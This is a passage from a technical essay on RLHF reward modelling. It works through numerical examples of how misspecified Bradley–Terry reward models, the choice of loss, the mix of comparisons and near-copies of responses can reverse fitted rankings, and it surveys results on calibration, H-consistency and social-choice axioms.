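The two projections differed in size but ranked the responses the same way in the medical example, but they can also rank responses differently. Suppose responses a, b and c have one feature, with values 0, 1 and 3, and target rewards of 0, 6 and 1. The raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards and compare every pair equally often. The reward model scores a response by multiplying its feature by a slope w. No slope fits well, because the target rises steeply from a to b and then falls from b to c, while the reward model's scores can only keep rising, keep falling or stay flat.

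The target differences are 6 for b over a, 1 for c over a and −5 for c over b. The corresponding feature differences are 1, 3 and 2. Least squares minimises

(6 − w)² + (1 − 3w)² + (−5 − 2w)² = 62 + 2w + 14w²,

which is lowest at w = −1/14, or about −0.071.

For log loss, the target differences become win probabilities of σ(6) = 0.9975, σ(1) = 0.7311 and σ(−5) = 0.0067. The equation for the optimum is

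σ(w) + 3σ(3w) + 2σ(2w) = 0.9975 + 3 × 0.7311 + 2 × 0.0067 = 3.204.

At w = 0, the left side equals 3. Near zero it rises at a rate of (1 + 9 + 4)/4 = 3.5, so w must be about 0.204/3.5 = 0.058. An exact numerical solution also rounds to 0.058.

| Reward function | a | b | c | Total squared distance | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Least squares | 0 | −0.071 | −0.214 | 61.93 | 0.488 |
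| Log loss | 0 | 0.058 | 0.175 | 62.16 | 0.478 |
| Same score for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.00 | 0.480 |

The least-squares projection ranks the responses a, b, c from best to worst, and the log-loss projection ranks them c, b, a. The target order is b, c, a, so neither projection puts the best response first. Each projection is the best available under its own loss, but under the other loss it is worse than giving every response the same score.

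At w = 0, each pair pulls the slope up or down by an amount that depends on the loss, which explains the reversal. Least squares multiplies the pair's feature difference by its target reward difference, while log loss multiplies it by the win probability minus one half.

| Pair | Feature difference | Reward difference | Pull in least squares | Win probability minus ½ | Pull in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
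| b over a | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| c over a | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.231 | 0.693 |
| c over b | 2 | −5 | −10 | −0.493 | −0.987 |
| Total | | | −1 | | 0.204 |

The sigmoid compresses the differences of 6 and 5 to nearly the same value, close to one half, but compresses the difference of 1 much less. The modest preference for c over a therefore gains influence, and its large feature difference multiplies that influence. The strong preference for b over c outweighs the other two pairs together in least squares, but not in log loss.

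The order reverses because the misfit is measured in probabilities instead of rewards. The logarithm isn't responsible, since minimising the squared error between predicted and true win probabilities also gives a slope of about 0.058. The approximation with p(1 − p) weights gets the sign right, but its slope of 0.30 is about five times too large because a nearly flat reward misses the difference between a and b by almost 6.

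Both slopes are small. The log-loss model predicts that c beats a 54% of the time and the least-squares model predicts 45%, while the true figure is 73%. The fitted log loss is 0.691, barely below the 0.693 of a model that scores everything equally and far above the floor of 0.213. With real data, however, the developer doesn't know the floor, and a loss near 0.693 could also mean that the raters are close to evenly split. A small slope can still do harm, because a policy trained with a weak enough penalty would favour c under the log-loss reward and a under the least-squares reward.

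White derived several tests for misspecification from the same theory, and Hjort describes one based on two estimates of the information in the data. With a single feature, it compares the average of x²q(1 − q) with the average of x²(z − q)², where q is the predicted probability that the first response wins, and z is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. The two averages agree when the model is correct. In this example they are 1.160 and 1.147, a difference of about 1%, even though the model is badly wrong. They are so close because (z − q)² is near 0.25 whichever response wins when q is near one half. Comparing predictions with results for each pair exposes the error, since the model predicts that c beats b 53% of the time and c actually wins less than 1%, but this requires many judgements of the same pair.

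Reversals can also occur without any limit on capacity. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses in two groups. The average log-odds between the groups favour the first group, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives that group a lower average score. This reversal occurs because no scalar reward can fit the preferences, whereas the raters in the example above follow a scalar reward perfectly.

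### When the two answers agree

If the target is realisable, both projections equal it, because its distance from itself is zero under any measure. Log loss then recovers the target under the same conditions as with unlimited capacity, namely that the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons connect all the responses. In the worked example, adding a feature that equals 1 for b and 0 for the other responses would make the target realisable, with a weight of 1/3 on the original feature and 17/3 on the new one. When raters differ from one another, the same reasoning applies with the unconstrained optimum in place of the target. A class that contains this optimum has no approximation error, but the optimum may still differ from mean utility.

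The restricted optimum and the closest representable reward also coincide if the distance matches the loss. A developer who needs accurate reward differences could ask raters how much better one response is, as Wang and colleagues did, and fit the answers with squared loss. This requires assuming that the steps of the rating scale are evenly spaced and mean the same to every rater. A developer who mainly needs accurate win probabilities can keep the log loss and measure distance by KL divergence. The restricted optimum is then the closest representable reward by definition, even if its reward differences are far from the target's.

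When the model cannot represent the target reward exactly, the restricted optimum under ordinary log loss only approximately matches the closest representable reward. If the misfit is small on every pair, the optimum is close to the least-squares projection with weights p(1 − p). For it to be close to the unweighted projection too, the weights must be similar across pairs. This holds when all the target differences are below 1 in absolute value, since the weights then lie between 0.197 and 0.25.

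If the target rewards in the worked example are a tenth as large (0, 0.6 and 0.1), with the responses and the feature unchanged, the model still cannot represent them. But least squares now gives a slope of −0.0071 and log loss gives −0.0069, so the two rank the responses identically. As the target rewards grow again, the log-loss slope changes sign when the largest difference between them reaches about 3.5, which corresponds to a win probability of 97%.

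Differences that large are plausible in real data. If every pair were equally hard to judge, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would imply that the better response wins 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.65. But real datasets mix close calls with obvious ones, so some pairs will have much larger differences, and the log loss and the squared distance diverge most on those pairs.

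Both distances are averages over the pairs in the data, so comparing some pairs more often can move either projection even if nobody's preferences change.

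## How the choice of comparisons changes the result

Developers choose which responses raters compare, which determines how much each pair counts in the population loss. With unlimited data, whether this weighting changes the result depends on whether the model class contains the target.

If the reward model can represent the target reward and the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the mix of comparisons does not affect what training converges to. The target reward minimises the loss on every pair at once, so changing how often each pair appears does not move the minimum. In the three-response example with the extra feature for b, training converges to the same weights whether raters compare b with c ten times as often as the other pairs or a tenth as often.

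Without that feature, no single slope fits all three pairs. The target rewards of a, b and c are 0, 6 and 1, and their feature values are 0, 1 and 3. Comparing only a and b would give a slope of 6, only a and c would give 1/3, and only b and c would give −2.5. The restricted optimum is a compromise between these slopes and can fall anywhere from −2.5 to 6, depending on the mix of comparisons.

### A reversal with no change in preferences

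With equal frequencies, the pairs (a, b) and (a, c) pull the log-loss slope upwards from zero with a combined strength of 1.191. The pair (b, c) pulls it downwards with a strength of only 0.987, so the fitted ranking is c, b, a. If raters compare b and c k times as often as each of the other pairs, the downward pull becomes 0.987k. When k exceeds 1.191/0.987, or about 1.21, the downward pull is the larger one, so the slope becomes negative and the ranking becomes a, b, c.

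| Comparisons of b and c, per comparison of each other pair | Log-loss slope | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.578 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.058 | −0.071 |
| 2 | −0.177 | −0.611 |
| Only b and c compared | −2.5 | −2.5 |

At the threshold, comparisons between b and c make up 38% of the total instead of 33%, a difference that could easily arise by accident. The least-squares slope also changes sign, at k = 0.9. The two losses therefore give opposite rankings only when k is between 0.9 and 1.21, and the equal mix happens to fall in that range.

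A model of unlimited capacity can have the same problem if no scalar reward fits the raters' preferences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that raters can express such preferences even when they share one reward function, if they attend more closely to some pairs than to others. In the Condorcet cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), comparing every pair equally often gave all three equal scores. If raters compare A and B twice as often as the other pairs, A scores 0.27 above B, with C halfway between. Doubling the comparisons of B and C instead would put B first and C last.

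### What a connected comparison graph guarantees

A comparison graph has a node for each response and an edge between any two that raters have compared. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) explain in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if the graph splits into separate groups, no amount of data can rank a response in one group against a response in another. Even if the graph is connected, a particular sample may not give finite scores, because a response that has won every comparison gets an infinite score. Bong and Rinaldo cite Ford's 1957 proof that the scores are finite exactly when, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other.

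With a fixed number of responses and finite target rewards, more data solves that problem. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) restates the standard result that the fitted scores converge to the true ones if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every edge keeps growing. The paper also covers the harder case in which the number of responses, n, grows too. If raters compare randomly chosen pairs and the rewards stay within a bounded range, the largest error in any score shrinks to zero, provided that the smallest probability of comparing a pair shrinks more slowly than (ln n)²/n. Under this condition, raters can still compare some pairs far more often than others.

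The layout of the graph still affects the speed of convergence. Han and colleagues treat each compared pair as a resistor that conducts better as comparisons accumulate. The main part of the error in a reward difference depends on the effective resistance between the two responses, which is the resistance of the whole network measured from one to the other. Suppose a, b and c each have a free score, b's true lead over c is 5, and raters compare every pair 1,000 times. For large samples, a pair's conductance is its number of comparisons times p(1 − p), which gives a standard error of 0.33 for b's lead over c. If raters never compare b with c directly, the two are linked only through a, and the standard error rises to 0.64. Both designs converge to the true lead, but the second needs about 3.7 times as many comparisons of each remaining pair for the same precision.

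These guarantees assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true, as does most of the consistency literature that Pukdee and colleagues survey. They also assume that each response's score is fitted separately. With the single-feature model, leaving out the comparisons between b and c keeps the graph connected but raises the slope from 0.058 to 0.578. This increases c's fitted lead over b from 0.12 to 1.16, when it should be −5.

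Real preference data rarely have connected comparison graphs. Procaccia and colleagues note that when a language model generates new responses for each rater, each response appears in only one comparison. A reward model can then link responses only through the features or parameters they share. For a linear head, the comparisons determine every weight if the feature differences in the data span the feature space. The optimum is then unique, though the model may still be unable to represent the target.

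### Reweighting the comparisons

A developer may have comparisons in one mix and want the best fit for another. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the inputs become more or less common, but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. The standard correction is importance weighting, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000, as *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) recounts. The method multiplies the loss on each comparison by

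weight = frequency in the desired mix / frequency in the data.

The average weighted loss then equals the ordinary loss under the desired mix. If half the data compare b with c and a quarter compare each of the other two pairs, a weight of 2/3 on the comparisons of b with c and 4/3 on the rest restores the equal mix. The slope then moves from −0.177 back to 0.058.

The correction does not make the model class any less limited, and no weight can make up for a kind of pair that is missing from the data. The developer also has to choose the desired mix. An even spread of comparisons is one natural choice, and under some conditions it keeps the fitted reward from contradicting preferences that all raters share.

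Weighting makes the fit noisier. Suppose the pair a and b makes up 1% of the data, the other two pairs split the rest, and the developer wants an equal mix. Each comparison of a and b then has a weight of about 33. By the usual rule of thumb (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), 10,000 weighted comparisons are about as informative as 865 unweighted ones. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the variance can rise sharply as the number of features grows.

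Weighting is unnecessary when the target is realisable. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that no method then beats the ordinary unweighted fit by more than a constant factor, however far the desired mix is from the data. The difference between the mixes affects the error only through a factor that multiplies 1/n, where n is now the number of comparisons. They also show that when the model is misspecified, the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong parameters while the weighted fit converges to the right ones. Their guarantee for the weighted fit requires an upper limit on the weights.

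Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that the realisability assumption approximately holds. This is plausible for a large network trained end to end on data from consistent raters, but less convincing for a linear head on frozen features or for pooled preferences that fit no scalar reward.

### Near-copies of a response

Comparison frequencies can also change without anyone intending it. Suppose a language model produces a second version of b that replaces one adjective with a synonym and has the same feature and target reward. If raters compare every pair equally often, the data now contain twice as many comparisons of a with b, and of b with c, as of a with c. The log-loss slope falls from 0.058 to −0.060, and the fitted ranking reverses. Copying c instead would also reverse the ranking, while copying a would raise the slope to 0.241.

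Voting theorists call such copies clones and have long known that the Borda count is sensitive to them. Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response sufficiently similar to an existing one changes the fitted rewards by an arbitrarily small amount. They prove that the usual log loss with a penalty on squared scores is not robust in this sense, even when every response can have any score and the data contain the exact win rates. The fit depends on each response's average win rate over all its opponents, so a copied opponent counts twice. With a single Bradley–Terry rater, unrestricted scores and no penalty, a copy would do no harm, because the same scores would still fit every pair.

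The proposed remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, and multiplies the loss on each pair by both responses' weights. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the original, so their total weight barely changes. If the raters' rewards vary smoothly with the features used to measure similarity, the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. The weighted loss approximates the loss on data spread evenly over the whole space, so the method is a form of importance weighting.

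Copying a response does not change the result, but the result depends on how the developer defines the feature space. In the three-response example, if possible feature values are spread evenly from 0 to 3, the weights of a, b and c are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The weighted slope is then −0.28 with or without the copy of b, whereas the equal mix gave a small positive slope. Being unaffected by copies does not show that an even spread over features is the mix the developer should want.

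Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of rater, who valued mentions of food, art and romance differently. An ordinary neural reward model scored romance highest on the original answers but art highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted version's average scores for the three topics changed little. The researchers designed the case to show the effect and draw no conclusion about how common it is. Their theory requires many comparisons of each pair, and they suggest clustering similar responses when each one appears only once.

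### Comparisons drawn from the policy under training

As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the mix of responses that the reward model has to score also changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this as covariate shift with a misspecified model. Even with unlimited data, a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses converges to the best fit for those responses, which is generally not the best fit for the responses the policy produces later.

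Collecting new comparisons from the current policy changes the reward model's limit in every round. Suppose a, b and c start out equally likely, raters compare pairs of independent samples from the policy, and each round fits the reward to that round's comparisons alone. With a weak KL penalty (τ = 0.1), the first round's slope of 0.058 leads the policy to produce c 67% of the time. Most of the informative comparisons in the second round are therefore between b and c, the slope falls to −0.23, and the policy produces a, the worst response, 91% of the time. In the third round, most of the informative comparisons are between a and b, and the slope rises to about 4.4. With a stronger penalty (τ = 1), the slope settles at about 0.037. Pooling old and new comparisons also makes the swings smaller. With equal numbers from the first two rounds, the second slope is −0.09 instead of −0.23.

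If the target is realisable, refreshing the comparisons cannot cause such swings in the limit. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves that fixed and refreshed comparisons both identify the best response when the class contains the target and the best response leads by a clear margin. The expected loss from choosing the wrong response falls exponentially with the number of fixed comparisons, and the total expected loss over all rounds stays bounded when the comparisons are refreshed.

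The experimental evidence favours refreshing the comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences and measured quality. In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, quality no longer collapsed with reward models trained only on the newest comparisons, although they had no more data than the first-round model. Training on a same-sized sample from all rounds worked slightly better, and training on all the comparisons worked best, but that dataset was four times as large. Most of the gains came within three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

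Importance weighting can adapt the reward model to the changing policy without new labels. The raters' choice probabilities cancel, so each comparison's weight is the probability that the current policy produces both responses, divided by the same probability for the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward network of only four hidden units. Retraining the reward model with these weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary training stalled.

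They then trained a model of 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of the raters. The full method won 73.6% of comparisons against reference summaries, compared with 62.9% for ordinary RLHF. That result is weak evidence about importance weighting itself, because the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 to control their variance, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its previous version instead of its starting point. In a separate run with one random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding the reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two.

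*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses throughout training, and reports faster learning and better results on a separate test set. None of these experiments isolates how much of the gain comes from addressing misspecification. With limited data, a reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar responses because it has seen too few of them, and fresh comparisons would help with that even if the model could represent the target exactly.

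## Whether the lowest loss also gives the fewest ranking mistakes

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Gradient descent can't maximise accuracy directly, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every ranking unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, such as the log loss. In a restricted class of reward functions, the one with the lowest loss can order most pairs wrongly even when another orders most of them correctly.

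### Calibration

Let u be the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the other one, so a negative u means a ranking mistake. The log loss is ln(1 + e^(−u)). Two common alternatives are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), and the exponential loss, e^(−u). All three are convex, meaning a straight line between any two points on the graph never falls below the graph.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, work out when minimising such a loss also minimises mistakes. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, whenever one outcome is more likely than the other, any score that fails to favour the likelier outcome has a higher average loss than the best score. A convex loss is classification-calibrated exactly when it has a single, negative slope at u = 0. The log loss is calibrated, with a slope of −½ there. A loss equal to e^(−u)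 for positive u and e^(−2u) for negative u is not, because its slope jumps at zero. With that loss, a tie gives the lowest average loss whenever the win probability lies between one third and two thirds.

For the log loss, the general inequality that Bartlett and colleagues prove implies

excess mistakes ≤ √(2 × excess loss).

Excess loss and extra ranking mistakes are each measured from the lowest value that any function could achieve. An excess loss of 0.02 allows up to 20 percentage points of extra mistakes, and an excess loss of 0.0002 allows up to two.

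"Any function" here means one that can favour either response in each pair independently. A reward model can't do that, because it computes each preference by subtracting one response's score from the other's. This limit doesn't matter if the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, since the target reward then orders every pair as the majority does. It can matter when preferences come from a mixed pool of raters. In Maskin's voting example, 55% prefer y to x, but the unconstrained optimum ranks x first and matches the majority on only two of the three pairs. The ranking y, x, z would match it on all three.

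### An optimum that is less accurate than its opposite

In the three-response example (feature values 0, 1 and 3, target rewards 0, 6 and 1), suppose raters compare b with c 1.3 times as often as each of the other pairs. The slope with the lowest log loss is then −0.024, which ranks a first, b second and c third. Most raters prefer b to a, c to a, and b to c, so this ranking is correct only for b and c, which make up 1.3/3.3 = 39% of comparisons. A slope of +0.024, which is also in the class, orders the other two pairs correctly, and they make up 61%.

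| | Log-loss optimum (−0.024) | Opposite slope (+0.024) |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 0.6928 | 0.6942 |
| Comparisons ordered as the majority would | 39% | 61% |
| Agreement with individual raters' choices | 47% | 53% |
| Target reward lost per comparison | 2.12 | 1.97 |

(The last row assumes that someone picks the higher-scored response from each pair and loses the difference in target reward whenever that is the wrong one.)

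Accuracy counts every comparison equally, but pairs with larger feature differences have more influence on the log-loss slope. The feature difference between b and c is twice that between a and b, which is enough for the b-c comparisons to outweigh the other two pairs together.

Another convex loss would not help. At a slope of zero, the pairs' contributions to the gradient are the same under every calibrated convex loss, up to a common factor. The hinge and exponential losses therefore also give a negative slope here, though of a different size.

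### How large the damage can be

In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) prove that for any convex loss and any small error rate, there is data on which some linear rule achieves that error rate but the linear rule with the lowest loss is almost always wrong.

Their construction also applies to reward models. Suppose a reward model's only feature is length. In 99% of comparisons, the responses differ by 5 words and every rater prefers the longer one. In the other 1%, they differ by 1,000 words and every rater prefers the shorter one. The common pairs pull the slope on length up with a strength of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, and the rare pairs pull it down with a strength of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The fitted model therefore prefers shorter responses and gets 99% of comparisons wrong, although a positive slope would get 99% right.

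The error rate can again be guaranteed if a good rule is right by a clear margin. This requires that the features are scaled so that no difference between responses has a length above 1, and that some rule with weights of length at most B favours the correct response by at least 1 in all but a share ν of comparisons. Ben-David and colleagues show that the hinge loss then leads to an error rate below (B + 1)ν, and that no convex loss can guarantee a rate below (B + 1)ν/2, or below 50% if that is smaller. With B = 5 and ν = 1%, the hinge guarantee is 6% and the limit for any convex loss is 3%. In the length example B is 200, so the hinge guarantee exceeds 100% and is useless.

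The choice of loss matters more as B grows. The lower limit on the worst-case error grows roughly in proportion to B for the log and hinge losses. It grows with the square of B for the squared hinge loss and exponentially for the exponential loss, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. Steep losses do badly because a few large, unavoidable mistakes can dominate the average.

### Consistency within a model class

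Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, replace calibration with H-consistency, which takes the model class, H, into account. A loss is H-consistent if any model in H whose loss is close enough to the lowest in H also has an error rate close to the lowest in H. They tested two losses on an artificial ten-category problem that linear scores could separate perfectly. Training with a loss that is consistent when every function is allowed gave 87.5% accuracy on new examples, while training with one that is not gave 94.4%.

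The first loss fits a separate probability for each category, while the second only requires the correct category to outscore its rivals. Changing the class of scoring functions can also restore consistency, and *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* derives a class that does so for losses like the first one.

The Bradley–Terry log loss compares scores, so it satisfies a weaker condition that Long and Servedio call realisable H-consistency. Suppose the raters are unanimous on every pair, some reward in the class reproduces all their choices, and the class also contains every multiple of that reward. Multiplying the reward by a large enough constant brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The loss on each misranked pair is at least ln 2, so the share of pairs that a fitted reward misranks is at most its average loss divided by ln 2. That share therefore approaches zero as the loss does.

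When raters are noisy, the reward model with the lowest log loss may not make the fewest ranking mistakes. For example, suppose a linear reward model has two features and is trained on three pairs of responses. The better response's features exceed the other's by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2), and it wins 98.2%, 73.1% and 60% of the time, respectively. Equal positive weights on the two features would order all three pairs correctly. But if the last pair appears a tenth as often as each of the others, minimizing the log loss gives weights of 3.12 and 1.26. The model then misranks the last pair, predicting that the better response wins only 36% of the time.

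### The minimisability gap

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, turn the property into an inequality that also applies before training reaches the optimum. In the later form that includes all the correction terms, it is

(mistakes − fewest in class) + gap for mistakes ≤ Γ((loss − lowest in class) + gap for loss),

where Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. The correction terms are minimisability gaps:

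minimisability gap = lowest average loss in the class − average over pairs of the lowest loss in the class on that pair.

The gap is the extra loss from having to use one reward function for all pairs instead of choosing the best member of the class for each pair separately. The gap for mistakes is defined the same way, with mistakes in place of loss. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) shows that the gap is zero when every function is allowed and never exceeds the approximation error, which is the class's lowest loss minus the lowest loss of any function.

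In the three-response example, a separate slope for each pair would fit the raters' probabilities exactly and have an average loss of 0.1975. The best single slope has a loss of 0.6928, so the gap is 0.4953. Even at this restricted optimum, the upper bound on excess mistakes from the log loss inequality is therefore √(2 × 0.4953) = 0.995. The actual figure is 0.44, so the inequality holds, but the gap is large enough to make the bound almost uninformative.

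### What is proved for pairwise ranking

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, prove that many common model classes have no useful bound for ranking, because Γ would have to be at least 1 everywhere. Their theorem covers linear scores and one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, both with bounded weights, and any family of networks with a shared limit on how fast scores can change with the input. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, extend the result to preference learning, including DPO.

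The proof assumes that every rater prefers the second of two responses, which are so similar that no function in the class can separate their scores by more than a tiny amount ε. A reward that scores the second response higher by ε has a log loss only ε lower than one that scores it lower by ε. Training can therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss and still order every comparison wrongly. Both gaps are zero here because the data contain only one pair.

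Ordinary classification avoids this problem because a constant term lets a classifier give a single input a large score. A reward model compares two responses by subtracting one score from the other, so a constant term cancels. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) includes bounds for the log loss in classification.

The theorem shows only that no single guarantee covers all data sources and all nearly optimal rewards, so Mohri and Zhong overstate it when they write that minimising the loss gives no guarantee about ranking errors. In the theorem's example, the exact optimum ranks the pair correctly. They also show that if the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the class contains the target, the gap for the log loss is zero and the exact optimum orders every pair in the data correctly. Ranking mistakes between near-copies often matter little in practice, but inserting "not"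 into a medical instruction can reverse its meaning while barely changing a smooth network's score.

Mao and colleagues recover useful bounds by letting the model abstain, for a fixed penalty, when two inputs are close. In their experiment on images, the best setting lowered the average penalty only from 8.33% to 8.25%, which is within the variation between runs.

Mohri and Zhong instead add a margin to the loss, so that the chosen response must outscore the rejected one by a set amount before the loss becomes small. Their bound then has an extra term for the class's inability to reach that margin. In their preferred version of DPO, the margin grows with the difference in meaning between the two responses. On a public preference dataset, this version raised ranking accuracy from 76.6% to 79.0% on clearly different pairs and from 59% to 70% on the most ambiguous fifth of pairs.

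Despite those gains, margins do not fix the failure in the three-response example. A fixed margin multiplies all the pulls at zero by the same factor, so the slope stays negative. The slope also stays negative if the margin is proportional to the feature difference.

Mohri and Zhong also recommend steeper losses, such as the cube of the hinge loss, for models that can produce only limited score differences. Their assumptions differ from those of Ben-David and colleagues, which explains the apparent contradiction. Mohri and Zhong assume that the model class can order every pair correctly and only lacks large enough scores. Ben-David and colleagues allow for pairs that even the best rule gets wrong, which is the more relevant case for a misspecified reward. In a test on HH-RLHF, the cubic loss reached 99.7% accuracy against 71.6% for the log loss. Human raters rarely agree that often, so the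 99.7% probably reflects how closely the model fitted its training pairs.

### Is accuracy the right goal?

When accuracy is measured against individual raters' choices, it partly reflects how strongly people prefer one response to another. Bartlett and colleagues use the identity that ordering a pair against its majority adds |2p − 1| to the error rate on that pair, where p is the win probability. Reversing a 51% preference therefore adds 2 percentage points, and reversing a 99% preference adds 98. But the increase can never exceed 100 points, so reward differences of 6 and 12 count almost equally.

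The objection does not justify the log-loss optimum in the three-response example, because the opposite slope also loses less target reward. It does justify the optimum if raters compare b with c 1.5 times as often as the other pairs. The log-loss optimum then matches the majority on only 43% of comparisons, against 57% for a positive slope, but it loses 2.00 units of target reward per comparison, against 2.14. Choosing the slope with more majority matches would therefore lose more target reward. But log loss does not measure lost reward either, and if raters compare b with c between about 1.21 and 1.4 times as often as the other pairs, its optimum is worse on all three measures.

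Minimising mistakes directly is also hard. For a linear reward, it means finding the plane that puts as many feature differences as possible on the correct side. Ben-David and colleagues note that this is NP-hard in general. Even if some rule succeeds with a clear margin, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear rule that does nearly as well, unless P = NP. These are worst-case results. With one feature, a developer only has to try both signs of its weight. The estimator that Aouad and colleagues propose also maximises the number of correctly ranked comparisons.

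A more basic problem is that accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. In the example, every positive slope gives the same accuracy. But under a KL penalty of fixed strength, a slope of 0.001 would leave the policy almost unchanged, while a slope of 1,000 would make it produce c almost every time. A developer who selects for accuracy therefore needs another criterion, such as the log loss, to set the scale.

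## When a fitted reward contradicts a unanimous preference

Minimising the log loss can produce a reward that ranks two responses the wrong way round, even when every rater prefers the same one and the model class contains rewards that rank them correctly. This mistake is avoidable, unlike those that occur because raters disagree or because no reward in the class orders every pair correctly.

### Linear social choice

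*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a setting called linear social choice. (This is Luise Ge, not the Ge of the covariate-shift result.) Each response has a fixed list of features. Each rater has a private set of weights on those features and ranks responses by their weighted sums, without noise. The reward model must also be a weighted sum of the same features, like a linear head on frozen features, so the model class contains every rater's reward function.

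The researchers judge a fitted reward by two axioms from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one option to another, the preferred option receives the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a single ranking, and some reward in the class produces that ranking, the fitted reward produces it too.

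Pareto optimality is a weak requirement here. Any one rater's weights satisfy it, because each rater shares every unanimous preference. An unrestricted reward model trained equally often on all pairs also satisfies it, because the model ranks responses by Borda count, and a response that everyone prefers to another has a higher average share of wins. Majority consistency is harder to satisfy. The Borda count can violate it, as in Maskin's example, so an unrestricted model can too.

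Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward can violate both axioms under a large family of losses. Suppose training minimises the sum of ℓ(reward of the rejected response − reward of the preferred one) over all comparisons. The theorem covers every ℓ that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing, which includes the log, hinge and exponential losses. For any such loss, there are responses and raters for which the optimal linear reward violates both axioms, even if the developer has every rater's complete ranking and counts all pairs equally.

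### Three responses and their near-copies

The proof starts with three responses, D, E and F, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose two thirds of the raters rank D above E above F, and the rest rank them in the reverse order. Every pair has the same two-to-one split, so the log loss is lowest when the scores are evenly spaced, at 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Only the weights (0.47, 0) produce these scores.

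We next add a near-copy of each response. D′ and E′ are 0.1 lower than D and E on the first feature, and F′ has features (−0.1, 0.05). The majority ranks the six responses D, D′, E, E′, F′, F, while the minority ranks them F′, F, E′, E, D′, D. Everyone prefers F′ to F. The table gives weights that produce these rankings, along with the weights that minimise the log loss.

| Response | Features | Majority, weights (1, 4) | Minority, weights (−1, 0) | Fitted reward, weights (0.42, 0.09) |
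|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| D′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| E | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| E′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| F′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| F | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted reward ranks F above F′, which violates Pareto optimality. It also violates majority consistency, because the class contains a reward function that gives the majority's ranking.

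Of the 15 pairs, 12 compare responses from different groups, such as D with E′, and these largely determine the weights because their feature differences are long. F and F′ are only 0.11 apart, so reversing their order adds very little to the loss. The best weights that tie F with F′ have an average loss of 0.655, against 0.653 for the optimum. Raters would have to compare F with F′ more than 4.3 times as often as each other pair before the fit ranked F′ higher. If the copies were ten times closer to the originals, that threshold would rise to about 41 times. As the copies approach the originals, their effect on the weights vanishes. Ge and colleagues use this continuity to prove that a reversal always occurs when the copies are close enough.

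The two responses in the reversed pair hardly differ, but the fitted reward also misranks responses outside the data that differ much more. A linear reward that misranks one feature difference also misranks every positive multiple of it. For example, a response with features (−10, 5) differs from F in the same direction as F′ does, but 100 times as far, so every rater would prefer it to F. The fitted reward scores it 3.8 below F and predicts that it would beat F only 2% of the time.

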